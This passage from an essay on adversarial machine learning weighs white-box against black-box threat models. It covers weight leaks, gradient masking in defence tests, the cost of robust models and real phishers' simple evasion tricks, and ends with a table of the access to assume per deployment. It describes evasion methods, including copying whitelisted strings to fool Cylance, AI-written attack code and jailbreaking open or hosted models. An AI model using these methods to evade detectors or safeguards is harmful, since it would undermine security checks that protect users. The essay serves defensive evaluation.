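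Hiding whether a model has a defence thus mainly protects vendors whose models have none. The secret also has only two possible values, so an attacker who gets two attempts can build one image on a defended surrogate and another on an undefended one. The study's analysis allows only one attempt.

### The chance that weights get out

Critics of the white-box assumption are mostly thinking of companies that run their own models. Fenaux and colleagues call white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because companies guard their weights closely. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) objects that researchers rarely justify the assumption, and argues that only a well-placed insider could supply complete knowledge of a classifier and its defence. If so, a fair test would include the company's measures for catching insiders. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating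 Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls black-box access the most realistic assumption for commercial applications and associates white-box access with open-source models, insiders and leaks.

An attacker doesn't need an insider at the vendor to get a shipped model. The number of people who could leak the model also grows with every sale. Suppose each party holding a model has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year. If the vendor holds the only copy, the chance of a leak within five years is 0.5%. With 1,000 recipients, it is over 99%.

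A leak matters more the longer the model stays in use. A company that retrains its spam filter every month can recover from a leak, because attacks built on the old weights gradually stop working. A carmaker can't rely on this if its cars run the same classifier for years.

### What a white-box test can miss

The third premise holds in principle, because someone who has the weights can still send queries. If $W$ is the set of attacks that are possible with the weights, $B$ the set that needs only queries, and $s(a)$ the success rate of attack $a$, then

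$$B \subseteq W \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{a \in B} s(a) \leq \max_{a \in W} s(a).$$

But a researcher can try only a few of the attacks in $W$. If those are badly chosen, their best success rate may be lower than that of a simple attack in $B$.

For example, suppose the vendor of the four-pixel stop-sign classifier from the beginning adds a step that rounds every brightness to one decimal place before computing the score. The rounding makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so a plain gradient attack fails every time and the vendor reports that the classifier withstands white-box attacks. But rounding does not remove changes of 0.1, and 3 of the 16 ways to move all four pixels by 0.1 still fool the classifier. An attacker without the weights who tries them all will succeed by the 14th attempt.

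Carlini and colleagues list several signs of such a failed test. If attacks that don't use gradients beat attacks that do, the defence is probably masking its gradients. An attack that takes many small steps should do better than one that takes a single step, and success should approach 100% as the permitted change grows. They also recommend creating attack images on a similar undefended model and trying them on the defended one. If those images work better than the white-box attack, that attack was too weak.

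A test may also use an attacker who has the weights but doesn't know about the defence. Passing such a test can mean little, as two defences presented at a major computer-vision conference in 2018 show. One replaced some pixels at random with nearby ones and then smoothed the image. The other cleaned each image with a second neural network before classifying it, and its developers acknowledged that their white-box attackers were unaware of the cleaning. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked each system with its defence included and reduced its accuracy to 0%, changing pixel values by at most 4 brightness steps out of 255. They used an unmodified standard gradient attack against the cleaning network.

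Attackers without the weights can also guess that there is a defence, so the black-box setting doesn't normally assume they are unaware of it. Athalye and Carlini explain that they originally defined the unaware attacker only to show that some defences failed even against such a weak attacker. A useful test needs an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it.

### The price of preparing for too strong an attacker

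Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. In Fenaux and colleagues' collection, undefended classifiers of small photographs averaged 94.0% accuracy and defended ones 87.7%. For larger photographs, the averages were 75.8% and 71.7%. The two groups contained different networks, so these gaps are only a rough guide to how much a defence reduces accuracy.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a way to decide whether that price is worth paying. Let $A$ be the ordinary model's accuracy, $z$ the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. Leaving out training costs, their break-even condition comes to

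$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) = c_n\,(1-p)\,z.$$

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents by resisting attacks, and the right side is the harm from its additional ordinary mistakes. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to $z = pA$. In Raff and colleagues' example, a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacked, so a robust replacement would have to be at least 94.05% accurate.

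With the average accuracies for small photographs, the formula gives these break-even points:

| Cost of a successful attack | Robust model pays off if attacks exceed |
|---|---|
| Same as an ordinary mistake | 6.7% of inputs |
| 10 times as much | 0.7% |
| 100 times as much | 0.07% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.007% |

The formula favours robustness, because it assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model handles attacked inputs as well as ordinary ones. Even so, the results differ greatly between products. A fraudster who tricks a bank's model may move the money abroad for good, which costs the bank far more than an honest customer's late payment. But a car that misreads a stop sign may be as dangerous whether the cause is an accident or an attack. A robust traffic-sign classifier that makes more ordinary mistakes could therefore cause more crashes than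 it prevents.

Training a robust model also takes more computation than ordinary training. Raff and colleagues put it at 100 to more than 1,000 times as much, which seems high. The usual method attacks each training image with PGD, which takes about eleven times as much computation with ten steps per image.

Working on gradient attacks also leaves a company less time for other defences. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises this concern about systems that detect network intruders, arguing that most defences against gradient attacks on them use a lot of resources and achieve little. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients or query it, and it is easier for them to make simple changes to network traffic that require no knowledge of the model.

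Almost all of these drawbacks come from building a defence. A vendor can still run a white-box test on its existing model, learn how badly it fails, and decide that the risk doesn't justify switching to a less accurate model.

### Attackers who guess

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the most detailed case against the white-box assumption. The team, which included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then looked for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords.

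In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 with uncertain classifications to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks on those 100 pages were simple. Scammers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Phishers had used such methods for decades, and none of them requires computing a model's gradients.

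Another case study describes how Facebook fights spam. A spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and suspicious activity before a deep-learning model examines the content of a post. Even an image that fools the model perfectly is of little use if Facebook has already closed the spammer's account. Someone who gets blocked usually can't tell which check was responsible.

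Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often measure the effort of an attack in queries, but query counts don't show how long an attack takes. The winning pair used the fewest queries but finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while one person working alone finished on day 12 with 608 queries. Both relied on their knowledge of web pages. In a malware contest the year before, the winners got past every detector by hiding each malicious program inside another program.

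Academic research looked very different. Of 1,549 papers at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 89% studied only neural networks, 63% used images, 20% experimented on real systems, and 27% didn't mention costs. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues added that only three papers had priced an attack in dollars, and none had counted the attacker's working time.

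Raff and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for most businesses. They rate white-box attacks of every kind "impractical", with a probability close to zero, and black-box attempts to fool a model "realistic". They reason that anyone who knows everything about a company's systems probably has easier ways to do harm. A hacker who can alter a hospital's scans to fool a diagnostic model could change the patient's record instead, and someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could steal the sign. The team based these ratings on judgement, not on measured attack rates.

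### Where the objection applies

The phishing study is good evidence that attackers use simple tricks when they can't see inside the model. To learn whether a page had fooled the detector, a scammer had to subscribe to the security company's product and wait to see whether the page appeared on its blocklist. The study provides little evidence about what the same scammer would do with the detector's weights.

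The sample could also have missed the best attacks. It contained only pages the detector was unsure about, but a strong gradient attack can make a model confidently wrong. The detector would have let such a page through without referring it to anyone. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove whether any given page came from a gradient attack.

The objection also doesn't cover leaks like those of LLaMA and Miqu, which didn't require anyone to compute gradients. Raff and colleagues doubt that stealing a model through queries is worthwhile, since the thief could build one instead, but that reasoning is much less persuasive when the thief already has the model file.

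Both papers also make exceptions for products like the traffic-sign classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that attackers can easily learn everything about an open system, and consider the perfect-knowledge assumption appropriate for research. Raff and colleagues recommend robust models where attackers have already stolen data, or where a motivated attacker can take apart a product that the vendor delivers to users. Their example is the antivirus program Cylance, which anyone could install at home. Researchers took it apart, found a list it used to recognise harmless programs, and copied strings from the list into malware, which Cylance then classified as harmless. Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for banks, governments, and companies that supply models for other companies' products.

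In the 2021 talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini, a leading researcher on attacks, urged the field to choose more realistic targets. He judged published attacks by whether they used new ideas, targeted a real system and assumed a realistic threat model. Attacks on ad blockers met all three criteria. An ad blocker runs in the user's browser, so an advertiser can install it and study it at leisure.

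### Whether AI has made white-box attacks cheaper

The phishing pages date from four months before ChatGPT's release. That same month, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave an economic reason for not prioritizing adversarial examples. He argued that they were cheap to calculate, but that it was expensive to engineer a tool that could produce many different attacks without an obvious common pattern.

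AI can now do much of that engineering. In 2023, the researcher who broke the AI-Guardian defence had GPT-4 write all the attack code. The autonomous attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI models can also break into a company's servers, which is one way to get weights. AI could also make it easier to extract encrypted models from phones, since an agent could probably do much of the work of studying each app.

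But AI also makes simple tricks easier. If an assistant can blur a thousand logos in a minute, a phisher has no more reason than before to learn gradient-based attacks. AI help with engineering should matter most where simple tricks fail, or where the attacker already has the model file and lacked only the skill to use it.

Recent papers haven't settled whether real attackers have changed their methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that an attacker might skip gradients and try random changes, keeping whichever works best. This is much the same strategy as using gradients, but the search is less efficient. The 2026 paper on network intrusion repeats, relying on earlier work, that there is no evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade detection. Nobody appears to have repeated the phishing study since AI assistants became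 common. Vendors therefore shouldn't treat attackers' lack of skill as lasting protection, although the evidence doesn't show that gradient attacks have become common.

### When a recipient can only send queries

Research on tracing attacks assumes instead that a recipient can query their own copy but can't read it. That assumption is reasonable for an online service that runs a separate version of the model for each customer, and for a sealed device that keeps the whole model inside secure hardware, as long as nobody breaks the hardware. It fails for most phone apps, for models on a customer's ordinary servers, and for devices that protect only some layers.

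The published methods of tracing through differences between copies are most useful for sealed devices, where the vendor doesn't see the queries and an altered sign may be the only evidence. They are less necessary for the online service, because the vendor can log every query. An account that submits thousands of nearly identical stop signs is suspicious whichever copy it queries.

The tracing experiments also assume that the attacker does not try to avoid being traced. An anonymous reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper considered it reasonable to design a defence for attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on their not knowing what the defender is doing. A recipient who has read about secret pixel masks could search for their own mask through queries, even on a sealed device. A vendor of such devices need not test its tracing method against white-box attacks,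 but it should still test the method against recipients who know how it works.

### What access to assume

In every row of the table below, the attacker should also know how the defence works, though not its secret keys.

| Deployment | Attacker's goal | Access to assume | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, used unchanged | Fool or jailbreak it | White-box access to the exact model | Anyone can download the same weights |
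| Private model made from an open parent and offered online | Jailbreak it | White-box access to the parent, and queries to the private model | The parent is public, and any customer can send prompts |
| Model in a phone app or a car's ordinary memory | Fool other people's copies | White-box access to one or more copies, but few attempts on the victim's | The recipient controls the device, and encryption alone doesn't hide the weights while the model runs |
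| Model in a phone app or a car's ordinary memory | Leak or resell it | White-box access, including further training | The thief needs only the file, and can alter it before passing it on |
| Model on customers' own servers | Leak it without being identified | White-box access to several copies | Administrators can normally read the memory, and customers can pool their copies |
| Whole model inside secure hardware | Fool other copies or avoid being traced | Unlimited queries to the attacker's own copy, with a second test that assumes white-box access if failure could injure people | The hardware hides the weights only until someone breaks it |
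| Closed model behind a website or API | Fool or jailbreak it | Limited queries and white-box access to surrogates | Outsiders rarely get the weights, but they can study similar models |
| Closed model behind a website or API | Steal the weights | An insider's or intruder's access, without the weights | White-box access would mean that the theft had already succeeded |
| Spam filter or intrusion detector that outsiders can't query | Get past it | No access to the model, but expert knowledge of spam or networks | Attackers get little feedback, and simple tricks often work |
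| Leaked copy on a pirate's server | Pass an ownership test | White-box access to the leaked copy, and control over its answers | The pirate has the file and can filter the vendor's questions |
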